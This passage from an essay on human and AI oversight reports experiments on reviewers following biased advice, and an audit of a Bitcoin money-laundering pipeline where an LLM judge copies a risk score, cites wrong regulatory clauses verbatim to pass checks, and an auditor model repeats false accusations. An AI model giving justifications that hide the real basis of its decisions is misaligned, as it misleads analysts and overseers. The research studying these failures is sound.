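nH Predict presents a harder problem, because the clinician may read the whole file and write down a plausible medical reason for ending care. Stays that end close to the projected date prove little, since a good forecast would produce the same pattern. An expert could instead compare stays before and after managers set the 1% goal. Suppose 40% of stays had ended within a day of the projection, and the share rose to 75% although neither the patients nor the model had changed. Better forecasting could not explain the rise. The likeliest explanation would be that clinicians had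 begun to fit their decisions to the goal, and a signature on each file would not reveal it.

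## Experiments on human reviewers

In the insurance lawsuits, courts have to infer from company records whether a doctor's review ever changed a decision. Researchers can test this more directly by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong or biased, and comparing their decisions with those of people who received good advice or none.

Lawmakers relied on human review well before most of these experiments. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some let staff override the algorithm, and some required the review to be "meaningful". Green concluded that most research showed people could not reliably do what any of these policies asked. The policies could also do harm, by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable and letting vendors and agencies shift the blame to front-line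 staff. Green wanted agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm and its human review worked, and to win public approval before using them.

Later experiments mostly support Green's doubts about reviewers but also show that people don't always defer to the machine. The evidence on blame is more mixed. Most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so their exact percentages may not carry over to a real office.

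### How closely people follow biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen job applicants. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable applicant therefore had to favour one group. Participants completed one round alone and three with recommendations from a simulated AI. The experiment produced 1,526 usable rounds.

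The estimates for well-paid jobs were:

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

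Participants removed about a fifth of the extreme bias and essentially none of the moderate bias, measured against an even-handed result of 50%. Some participants who rated the advice as poor still shifted towards it.

Participants could follow the advice without choosing a much worse applicant, because the four serious applicants were about equally good and the AI never recommended the unsuitable one. Each participant also saw the extreme bias only once, and two recommended applicants from the same group could have been a coincidence. The study is therefore better evidence that people miss a bias visible only across many cases than that they will accept an obviously bad choice.

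Professionals were much less obedient in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The "applicants" were members of the public who had done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well.

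One group of professionals worked without AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed both AIs equally, but neither very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The advice still affected the outcome. Professionals working alone favoured women, while those with the biased AI favoured men. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but bias by nationality remained.

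Participants often disagreed with the AIs, but this wasn't a useful check, because most would have earned more by following either AI every time. The biased AI was slightly more accurate on the researchers' data, so participants had a financial reason to follow it despite the warning.

The American participants may have followed the advice more closely because they had little else to distinguish the candidates. The European participants chose between applicants who differed in age, education and income, and they had views about which of these mattered. The people making the final decisions did not reliably filter out the bias in either study.

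### Whether explanations help

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested an apparent remedy, giving reviewers the model's reasons, in a real competition for health projects run by MIT Solve. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 proposals should advance. They worked without AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

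Screeners with AI assistance were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. They followed recommendations on questions of judgement 12 percentage points more often when these came with a rationale, but a rationale made no significant difference on factual criteria. Experts were just as susceptible as other screeners.

A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Both groups that used AI outperformed the people working alone, but the rationales increased agreement without improving quality. They may also have led screeners to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

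So GPT-4 helped the screeners, but finding out whether they improved on its decisions would require comparing their decisions with GPT-4's own. Studies without this comparison can't show that a human reviewer corrects a model.

Explanations have also disappointed in medicine. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians. Their diagnoses were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when the AI was systematically biased, and explanations in the form of images gave them no significant protection. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen showing an AI agent's assumptions and its task requirements. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

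### Why reviewers miss errors

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that weaken human control while preserving its appearance. The causes differ, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

Lack of time is the easiest problem to see, as with the 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified CV to imitate real hiring, but everyone had the same limit, so their experiment didn't measure how much more time would help. Having time and taking an active part are not enough to ensure careful review. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, described prompting the AI and approving its actions while thinking only about whether the final result worked.

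Other reviewers have no independent evidence. The Dutch benefits official knew that a file had a high risk score but not why, so more time with the score would not have helped. A rationale written by the same model is a poor substitute for independent evidence, because the reviewer would only be comparing the model's output with more of its own output.

A reviewer may also see the error but lack the authority to correct it. Michigan's fraud examiners had to apply the same rules as the software, including the rule that anyone who did not respond was guilty.

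Reviewers can face pressure not to disagree with an AI even where the rules allow it. UnitedHealth allegedly disciplined staff who departed from its forecasts. The pressure can also be subtler. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the European professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues found that the interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

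Finally, there may be few errors to find. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each file will come across a mistake every 50 minutes on average if one file in ten is wrong, but only about every 83 hours if one in 1,000 is. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research that found the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI improves. Some organisations might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps their staff alert.

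### How much checking is worthwhile

Even a diligent reviewer has reason to check a better model less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models this trade-off. Suppose a model is wrong with probability *q*, a minute of checking costs *c*, and a missed error costs *L*. If checking for *t* minutes leaves a chance *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup> of missing an error, the expected cost per file is

*ct* + *qLe*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>.

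This is lowest when *t* = (1/λ) ln(λ*qL*/*c*), or zero if that number is negative. With invented values of €1 a minute for checking, €500 for a missed error and λ = 0.2, the results are:

| Model's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Files still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 minutes | 90% | 1% |
| 2% | 3.5 minutes | 50% | 1% |
| 1% | 0 minutes | 0% | 1% |

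The whole benefit of the better model goes to the lender as saved time, and applicants are no safer. This exact result depends on the assumption about how quickly people find errors, and the paper shows that the result fails under some alternative assumptions. The general point that people who expect fewer errors should check less does not depend on that assumption.

The best checking time also depends on whose losses count. If a wrongful refusal costs the lender €500 and the applicant another €4,500, counting both losses raises the best checking time for a model with a 2% error rate from 3.5 minutes to 15. A lender that considers only its own losses will therefore check too little, even if its underwriters are conscientious.

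### What agreement rates can show

A reviewer should usually agree with an accurate model, so a high agreement rate does not prove that she is rubber-stamping its output. Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Four reviewers might handle them as follows:

| Reviewer | Agreement with the model | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
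| Perfect | 95% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful but fallible | 95% | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Overrides 5% at random | 95% | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Signs everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Three of the reviewers have the same agreement rate, but one eliminates the errors and another nearly doubles them. An employer that set a 5% override target could end up with the reviewer who overrides at random. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about high correction rates and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases. Telling such reviewers apart requires knowing which decisions were wrong, either by planting errors or by having independent experts decide a sample again.

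The table also shows why it is hard to improve on a good model. The fallible reviewer catches 60% of the errors. If she wrongly overturned more than 30 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 3%, she would do more harm than good. With a model that is 99% accurate, her limit would be 6 in 990, or about 0.6%. These limits hold only if all errors are equally serious. If a wrongful refusal does more damage than a wrongful approval, she should overturn refusals more readily.

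### When people improve decisions

According to *READY or Not* (2026), a meta-analysis of 106 studies found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI on their own, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

People can also do well when they have information the model lacks. Green notes an exception to the generally poor record, at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there overrode many risk scores that were wrong because of a software fault. They could compare the score with what the caller had said and with the family's records, and they had the authority to override it. The underwriter in the loan example lacks both that kind of information and that authority.

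Checkable facts also help reviewers. In the MIT Solve competition, screeners who clicked around more when the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to override it. The clicking may not have caused the overrides, since screeners who already doubted a recommendation had more reason to investigate, and an override isn't necessarily right. But a screener can settle a factual dispute by opening the application, and it is much harder to settle whether an idea is promising.

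Reviewers can spend their time better if they know where the model is weak. Wharton's account of the research recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the weak ones. But in workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI that graded tests began by regrading everything themselves. Some then proposed looking first at unusual answers and at students to whom the AI had given failing grades.

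The power to stop a process is valuable when stopping does little damage. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which evaluated 280 runs of AI-assisted social science, counted it as a success when the lead researcher detected a design flaw and refused to approve publication. Holding back a doubtful paper is usually harmless, but in lending or health insurance, stopping means refusing someone a loan or coverage, which may itself be the wrong decision.

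### Who feels responsible, and who gets the blame

Reviewers seem to feel less responsible when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI disabled the actions it considered unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one. They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash.

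Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly from each other. A small but genuine choice may therefore be enough to preserve a sense of responsibility. However, the participants were not trained overseers, and the crash was not real. An employer could also exploit the result by offering a second option that no sensible person would choose.

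Observers make a similar distinction. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) gave each of 300 adults one of three accounts of a legal decision that had gone wrong and asked them to rate responsibility from 1 to 7.

| The reviewer's role | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the evidence; AI only organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
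| Could inspect the evidence and reject the AI's recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Mainly checked for procedural errors before confirming | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer's share of responsibility fell as her role shrank, but she kept a good deal of it even when her role was nominal. The accounts changed the AI's task and the reviewer's authority together, so the study can't show which mattered more.

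Two other studies appear to conflict. A summary from MIT, *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), reports that people held a biased decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed. The scenarios came from courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. The summary gives no sample size or effect size, which makes it weaker evidence.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people assigned *more* responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another person. In four experiments with about 1,800 people in total, participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loan applications, with no indication of which member was at fault. They gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an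 AI. This held even for participants who imagined themselves as the human. Participants seemed to see the AI as having less freedom to act. The researchers had not preregistered the experiments, which makes the result somewhat less secure.

Much of the conflict comes from the studies making different comparisons. The MIT study tested whether an AI adviser reduces blame, and found that it did, about as much as a human adviser. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI colleague with a human one. An AI could absorb some of the blame that a lone decision-maker would have carried, but less than a human colleague would. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) fits this reading. When someone followed selfish advice, participants held an AI adviser almost as responsible as a human one, with average scores of 35.7 and 37.8.

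These findings partly support Green's warning that human review shifts blame to front-line staff, and Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. People blame a reviewer less when she has little control, at least when a researcher has described her role to them. A rejected applicant who sees only a signature on a letter has no such description. Blaming the AI also holds no one to account, since software can't pay compensation or answer questions. Most of these studies asked people to divide responsibility between the human and the AI, and left out the company that chose the software and decided how much time the reviewer had.

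## An audit of a money-laundering detection pipeline

The reviewer in a decision chain can also be a language model, and researchers can test a model in ways they can't test a person. They can hold a case fixed, switch off one component or change a single number, and run the decision again. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang et al., 2026) does this with a research pipeline that looks for money laundering in Bitcoin transactions. In pipelines of this kind, a language model writes a justification for each flag, citing the regulations, for a compliance analyst to read. The paper tests whether the component that wrote the justification had also caused the flag, and finds that it usually had not.

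### How the pipeline flags a transaction

The transactions come from Elliptic++, a public dataset of about 203,000 Bitcoin transactions and 822,000 wallets. Its features are anonymous numbers, so a reader can't tell what most of them mean. Each transaction passes through six steps:

1. A detector scores how likely the transaction is to be illicit, and a second model scores the wallets involved.
2. An investigator agent, which can make a limited number of database queries, gathers evidence about the transaction and its neighbours.
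3. A compliance agent searches six regulatory documents for relevant clauses. Software deletes any citation that doesn't match the retrieved text.
4. A language model called the judge reads the evidence, the clauses and the transaction's score, and decides whether to flag it. In the standard set-up this is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.
5. A gate checks the judge's flag against the clauses it cites and cancels the flag if they don't support it.
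6. A fixed rule flags the transaction anyway if any of its wallets scores at least 0.90.

A flagged case becomes a suspicious activity report, the formal notice that financial firms send to the authorities, only if it also has a transaction score of at least 0.70.

The wallet rule can flag a case without the judge, much as the lender's rule about moving house could refuse an applicant whatever the model recommended. The transaction score also affects the decision in two ways, because the judge reads it and the cut-off for reports uses it. An analyst who sees a flag and a fluent justification can't tell from them which component was responsible.

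### Three ways to measure a component's part

To measure what a component contributes, the researchers first had to define its absence. When switched off, a judge abstains, a gate lets every flag through, and a rule never fires.

The *degree of responsibility* describes a single decision. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed it in 2004 to deal with overdetermination, where the but-for test finds no cause at all. It counts how many other components would have to change before the one in question became a but-for cause. If the smallest such number is *k*, the degree of responsibility is

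1/(1 + *k*).

A but-for cause is decisive without any other changes, so its responsibility is 1. If the judge and the wallet rule would each have flagged a case alone, switching off either one makes the other decisive, so *k* is 1 and each gets 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, five people would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any remaining supporter could swing the result, so each voter gets 1/6.

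In the loan example with the extra rule, the measure gives the score, the model and the rule 1/2 each, so none of the people behind them can now say that their part made no difference. The underwriter still gets 1 because her review was a but-for cause, so the measure does nothing to stop blame from falling on the last person in the chain.

*Shapley credit*, which Lloyd Shapley devised for game theory in 1953, averages over different combinations of active components. Suppose someone switches the components on one at a time and records how much each changes the probability of a flag. A component's credit is its average effect over all possible orders. For *n* components, the credit of component *i* is

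φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *S* runs over every set of components that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of components in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of a flag when only the components in *S* are active.

For example, suppose the judge flags a transaction, the gate cancels that flag, and the wallet rule flags the transaction as well.

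| Order of switching on | Rule | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, judge, gate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule, gate, judge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge, rule, gate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge, gate, rule | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Gate, rule, judge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, judge, rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5/6 | 2/6 | −1/6 |

The credits add up to 1 because the full pipeline flags the transaction and an empty one would not. The gate's credit is negative because it tends to prevent flags.

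The judge gets a third of the Shapley credit here, but its degree of responsibility is zero because the gate blocked its flag. Chaughule and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they tried a version of the wallet rule that could also clear transactions. In eight instances where the gate had already rejected every flag, this power had a credit of −1/6 and a degree of responsibility of zero. Someone investigating one decision needs the degree of responsibility, while Shapley credit is more useful for judging what a component adds to the system in general.

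*Mediation analysis* traces how an upstream signal reaches the decision. Because the pipeline is software, the researchers could show one score to the judge and a different one to the rules. Write *Y*(*a*, *J*(*b*)) for the average outcome when the rules read score *a* and the judge reads score *b*. If the score rises from *s* to *s*′, then

direct effect = *Y*(*s*′, *J*(*s*)) − *Y*(*s*, *J*(*s*)),

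indirect effect = *Y*(*s*, *J*(*s*′)) − *Y*(*s*, *J*(*s*)).

For suspicious activity reports, raising the score from 0.1 to 0.9 for the rules alone increased the share of cases reported by 32 percentage points. This is the direct effect, which bypasses the judge. Raising the score for the judge alone, to measure the indirect effect that passes through it, did not change the share, because the rules still received a score below 0.70 and blocked the report. Raising it for both increased the share by 41 points. The extra 9 points required both changes, because the score also affected which clauses the judge cited, so they can't be attributed to either effect alone.

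### Who caused the flags

The researchers applied these measures to 120 transactions, running the judge five times on each. Eighty were licit, half with high transaction scores and half with low ones. The other 40 were "hard cases" connected to wallets labeled illicit in the dataset, though only eight of these transactions were themselves illicit.

| Cases | Wallet rule | Judge | Gate | Share flagged |
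|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licit controls (80) | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 | 49% |
| Hard cases (40) | +0.775 | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| All (120) | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 | 59% |

The wallet rule accounted for about 94% of the net credit for flags. The judge never flagged a hard case. It flagged only licit transactions, and the gate cancelled most of those flags. An analyst who read the judge's reasoning to learn why the pipeline had flagged a transaction would therefore usually not find the cause. The analyst would need to question whoever trained the wallet model and chose 0.90 as the threshold.

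A rule can receive a large share of the credit without working well. This one fired on only four of the eight illicit transactions, while the pipeline flagged about 66 of the 112 licit ones. In a second test, on transactions from outside the wallet model's training period, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions (46%) and 18 of 48 licit ones (38%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The wallet rule produced every flag in this test. The data did contain better clues, since a simple statistical model that combined ten features of the transaction network caught 38% of the illicit cases while flagging 12% of the licit ones.

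The credit figures also depend on the pipeline running as intended, and at first it did not. The researchers had not set how much text the judge could process at once, so the server silently cut off long prompts. When they reproduced the fault, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases, its credit was indistinguishable from zero, and the gate's credit changed from negative to positive. Yet the credits imply that the pipeline still flagged about 58% of cases, almost the same as before, because the wallet rule kept working without the judge. Someone monitoring only the number of flags would probably not have noticed that the judge was failing.

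### A judge that copied the score

Chaughule and colleagues also tested the judge alone, to see whether it based its decisions on the evidence or the score. They used 76 sets of evidence and changed only the score, from 0.10 to 0.90. Some sets described fictional transactions in plain language and came in matched pairs, which differed only in the facts that made one transaction a violation. Others came from the real Bitcoin data, which has anonymous features.

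The pipeline's own prompt included an instruction to match the verdict to a risk level calculated from the score, so a judge that did this was partly following instructions. The researchers therefore tried a neutral prompt as well, which described the score as an uncertain estimate. The table shows how many percentage points the share of flagged cases rose when the score went from 0.10 to 0.90.

| Judge | Readable pairs, pipeline prompt | Readable pairs, neutral prompt | Bitcoin data, pipeline prompt | Bitcoin data, neutral prompt |
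|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

(The zero for Qwen2.5 14B is no sign of independence, because it flagged nothing at all in that condition.)

In the conflict tests, the researchers paired a clear violation with a low score or a compliant transaction with a high one. The pipeline's standard judge followed the wrong score 96% of the time, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5 14B and 16% for Llama 3.1 70B. The larger Llama model could decide from readable facts, but on the Bitcoin data it followed the score every time, regardless of the prompt.

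Following the score is reasonable when the judge cannot understand the other evidence, since the detector is fairly accurate. But a judge that does this adds nothing to the detector, and its written reasons make it look as if there was a second assessment. This resembles automation bias in people.

Copying the score had little effect on flags in the full pipeline. The Llama judge flagged nothing when given a score of 0.1 or 0.3 and everything when given 0.7 or 0.9, yet the final share of flagged cases moved by only 3.7 percentage points. The gate cancelled nearly all the judge's flags, and the wallet rule decided the rest.

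### Genuine quotations of the wrong rule

The pipeline's software removed at least one unsupported citation from 37 of 160 stored assessments, and all 202 remaining citations matched the retrieved text. The researchers tested whether the judge's verdicts depended on the cited clauses by keeping the facts of each readable case and swapping in clauses about a different kind of money laundering. They also hid the score.

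The standard judge flagged 100% of violations when it had the right clauses and 90% when it had the wrong ones. In 50 of its 123 flags under the wrong clauses, it quoted one of those clauses word for word as its basis. The 70B model did the same in 103 of 138 flags. Every quotation passed the citation check, which confirms only that the words appear in the source. Qwen2.5 14B did better with the neutral prompt, and its flag rate fell from 99% to 41% when the clauses no longer applied.

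A flag that cites the wrong clause can still be correct if the transaction broke another rule, but its justification is wrong. Checking the quotation against the regulation won't reveal the mistake, because the quoted text does appear there. An analyst has to know the law well enough to see that the clause concerns something else.

### How a hidden score leaked through

As a remedy, the researchers built a version of the pipeline that hid the score from the judge, ran the wallet rule separately, and sent disagreements to a person. The Llama judge then flagged every case, licit or not. Qwen2.5 14B was more selective, but it flagged 72% of the licit transactions with high scores and only 37% of those with low scores, even though it could not see the scores.

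The investigator agent had seen the scores when it gathered the evidence, and this changed how it worked. The number of wallets it looked up, the errors its tools returned and whether it ran out of steps were all clues to the score. Given a random high-score case and a random low-score one, a simple classifier using only such features could tell which was which 80% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the labels, it did no better than chance. A lender would have the same problem if it hid a credit score from the underwriter but gave her a file from a colleague who had seen it, because she could infer from a thick file that the colleague had been suspicious.

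Clause retrieval also leaked the score, because the pipeline's searches varied with it. Those searches found only 14% of the clauses relevant to each readable case, while searches based on the facts found 52%. Hiding a score from the last reviewer is therefore not enough if earlier steps have already used it.

### How far the audit reaches

The main test included only eight illicit transactions and the second only 26, too few to reliably estimate how much laundering the pipeline catches. The judges were open models released in 2024, far behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger judge would probably resist a wrong score better when the facts are readable, but it would have the same trouble with anonymous numbers. The researchers wrote the readable cases themselves, without review by compliance officers. Several of the violations paraphrase the clauses they break, which makes them easier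 than real cases. In 17 of 154 investigations, one of the investigator's tools revealed information derived from the correct labels.

The finding about the wallet rule depends less on the model, because the rule can flag a case whatever the judge writes. Chaughule and colleagues found similar arrangements in two other published pipelines, though they used small samples and a weaker model than the original developers used. One of them, OCR-APT, looks for cyberattacks in computer logs. A detector picks out suspicious activity, and a language model writes a report on it. When the researchers gave the language model 26 pieces of activity, 18 of them harmless, it described all 26 as attacks.

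RiskTagger uses a language model to grade how suspicious a cryptocurrency address is, but its code gives every grade the same final label. Rerunning identical inputs changed the grade for 21 of 40 addresses but the final label for at most two. A better model would give steadier grades, but those grades still wouldn't affect the label.

### An auditor that repeated accusations

Chaughule and colleagues could rerun the whole pipeline because they controlled all of it. When different companies own different components, an auditor may have only the reports each company files. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated this situation with a supply chain of six AI agents, which handled raw materials, manufacturing, inspection, freight, distribution and retail. Each agent saw only the information available at its own step, and reported whether anything looked wrong and, if so, where the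 problem had probably begun.

In half the runs, Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier records or a missing certificate. The other half were identical but had no defect. Each run required one request per agent, which came to 345,600 requests for each of two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Arslan first set out to test whether responsibility diffuses among the agents themselves. Arslan told some agents that they were individually responsible for reporting problems, and others that they shared the duty. The preregistered prediction was that sharing the duty would do more damage as the number of companies in the chain rose from one to six. Neither model showed this. In a later exploratory analysis, agents with individual responsibility were about 4 to 6 percentage points better at telling defective runs from clean ones,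 regardless of the number of companies. For GPT-4.1 mini, this advantage depended heavily on the wording.

A different model, Qwen3-30B, then acted as the auditor. It read the six reports and the initial paperwork, and was told there might or might not be a defect. The table shows how often it blamed one of the companies.

| What had happened | GPT-4.1 mini agents | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents |
|---|---|---|
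| There was a defect | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| No defect, but an agent raised a false alarm | 34.4% | 62.6% |
| No defect, and no agent raised an alarm | 0% | 0% |

In the 7,996 runs in the bottom row, the auditor accused no one, which was correct every time. The zeros alone therefore don't prove that it would miss a defect that the agents had missed. The middle row is more worrying because, with the Claude agents, the auditor blamed an innocent company after a false alarm more often than it blamed anyone when there was a real defect. The rate after false alarms comes from 281 runs, because those agents rarely raised them.

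The auditor also rarely located real defects when the agents had pointed to the wrong place. In runs where no GPT-4.1 mini agent had named the true source, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing among the five possible steps. When it read the original documents instead of the reports, it found the source in 60.3% of the same runs, which shows that the information was available and the auditor could use it.

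Arslan then deleted one phrase from each report, the agent's opinion about where the problem had begun, and left everything else unchanged.

| Agents | Their suggestions | Auditor correct with the opinion | Auditor correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Included the true source | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Included the true source | 80.6% | 71.6% |

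Removing the opinions helps when they are wrong and does harm when they are right. With the GPT-4.1 mini agents, the gain was 41.2 points and the loss 14.7, so removal pays off if the agents are wrong in more than

14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7) ≈ 26%

of runs. They were wrong in about 60%. The break-even point for the Claude agents was about 25%, and they were wrong in about 27%, so removal made hardly any difference overall.

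Stronger auditors had the same weakness to varying degrees. When the agents' suggestions were wrong, GPT-5 found the true source in 5% of runs with the GPT-4.1 mini agents and 16% with the Claude agents. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 13.5% and 46%, respectively. Both did better without the suggestions, and Sonnet 5 reached 76.5% with the Claude agents. Arslan repeated the experiment with a simulated software supply chain, where removing wrong suggestions helped even more and removing correct ones did no clear harm.

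Both supply chains were artificial, and Arslan thought of deleting the phrase only after seeing the first results. The later tests, with stronger auditors and with the software chain, followed plans fixed beforehand, which makes the basic effect more credible. The size of the effect among real companies is unknown. Real suppliers also have a motive to blame somebody else, which the simulated agents lacked.

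### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Other researchers give a language model the log of a failed task and ask it to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. A 2025 benchmark, Who&When, established this problem, known as *automated failure attribution*, using logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Human experts labelled each failure with its decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. In the terms of the loan example, this is the earliest but-for cause. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

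Accuracy has since risen a good deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map how each step used information from earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps forwards and backwards. This method found the right agent in 72.3% of the benchmark's 184 failures and the right step in 52.7%. The long logs, some of which run to more than 100 steps, remain harder. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 50% of the short logs but 32.8% of the long ones.

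A stronger model doesn't reliably help. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested its method with five models, and the one that did best on short logs, at 51.6%, came second to last on long ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked several leading models directly for the answer. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs, but no model found the right step in more than 39.3%. These last two percentages correspond to a test set of only 28 logs.

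Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of smaller open models. These classifiers often located the faulty step when the models' own answers did not. For one Qwen model on the short logs, the classifier was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The classifiers had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but the result still suggests that a model's internal activity can contain information that its answer leaves out.

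The log may be the main obstacle to attribution. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes at least 21% of Who&When's failures impossible to attribute reliably. The paper introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with full records of inputs, outputs and tool use. With these records, the paper's method found the step that caused the failure in 30.3% of cases, compared with about 17% when given only the outputs. Rerunning parts of the task to test suspected causes raised the figure to 33.3%.

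| Benchmark | Source of the result | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | Original benchmark | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, all 184 failures | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, 58 long logs | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| TraceElephant, without reruns | Chen and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

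The high scores in the last row come from a different kind of test. *Who&When Pro* replayed the beginning of a successful run and then inserted an error. It kept the result only if the task then failed, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so the cause is known without relying on an expert's opinion. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, since a model simply given the whole log found the right step about 70% of the time. Training on the task also helps. On another benchmark, the small specialised model in Jiang, Ran and colleagues' *ASCon* (2026) found the right step in 63.3% of cases, while the general-purpose models tested alongside it found it in at most a third.

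A method that is right half the time can help an engineer decide where to look first, but its results would be poor evidence in a dispute between two suppliers, especially if one of them had written most of the log.

Even the answers counted as correct depend on a choice about how to assign responsibility. When TraceElephant's experts first labelled the failures independently, they agreed only moderately on the decisive step. TraceElephant also uses different rules from Who&When. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, lets it through. Who&When blames the first agent, because correcting its error would have saved the task. TraceElephant blames the checker, because the task could still have succeeded until the checker failed. Under TraceElephant's rule, the underwriter would be responsible for the wrongly refused loan, unless whoever applied the rule also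 asked whether she had the time and information to check.

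## How Colorado and the European Union assign duties and fault

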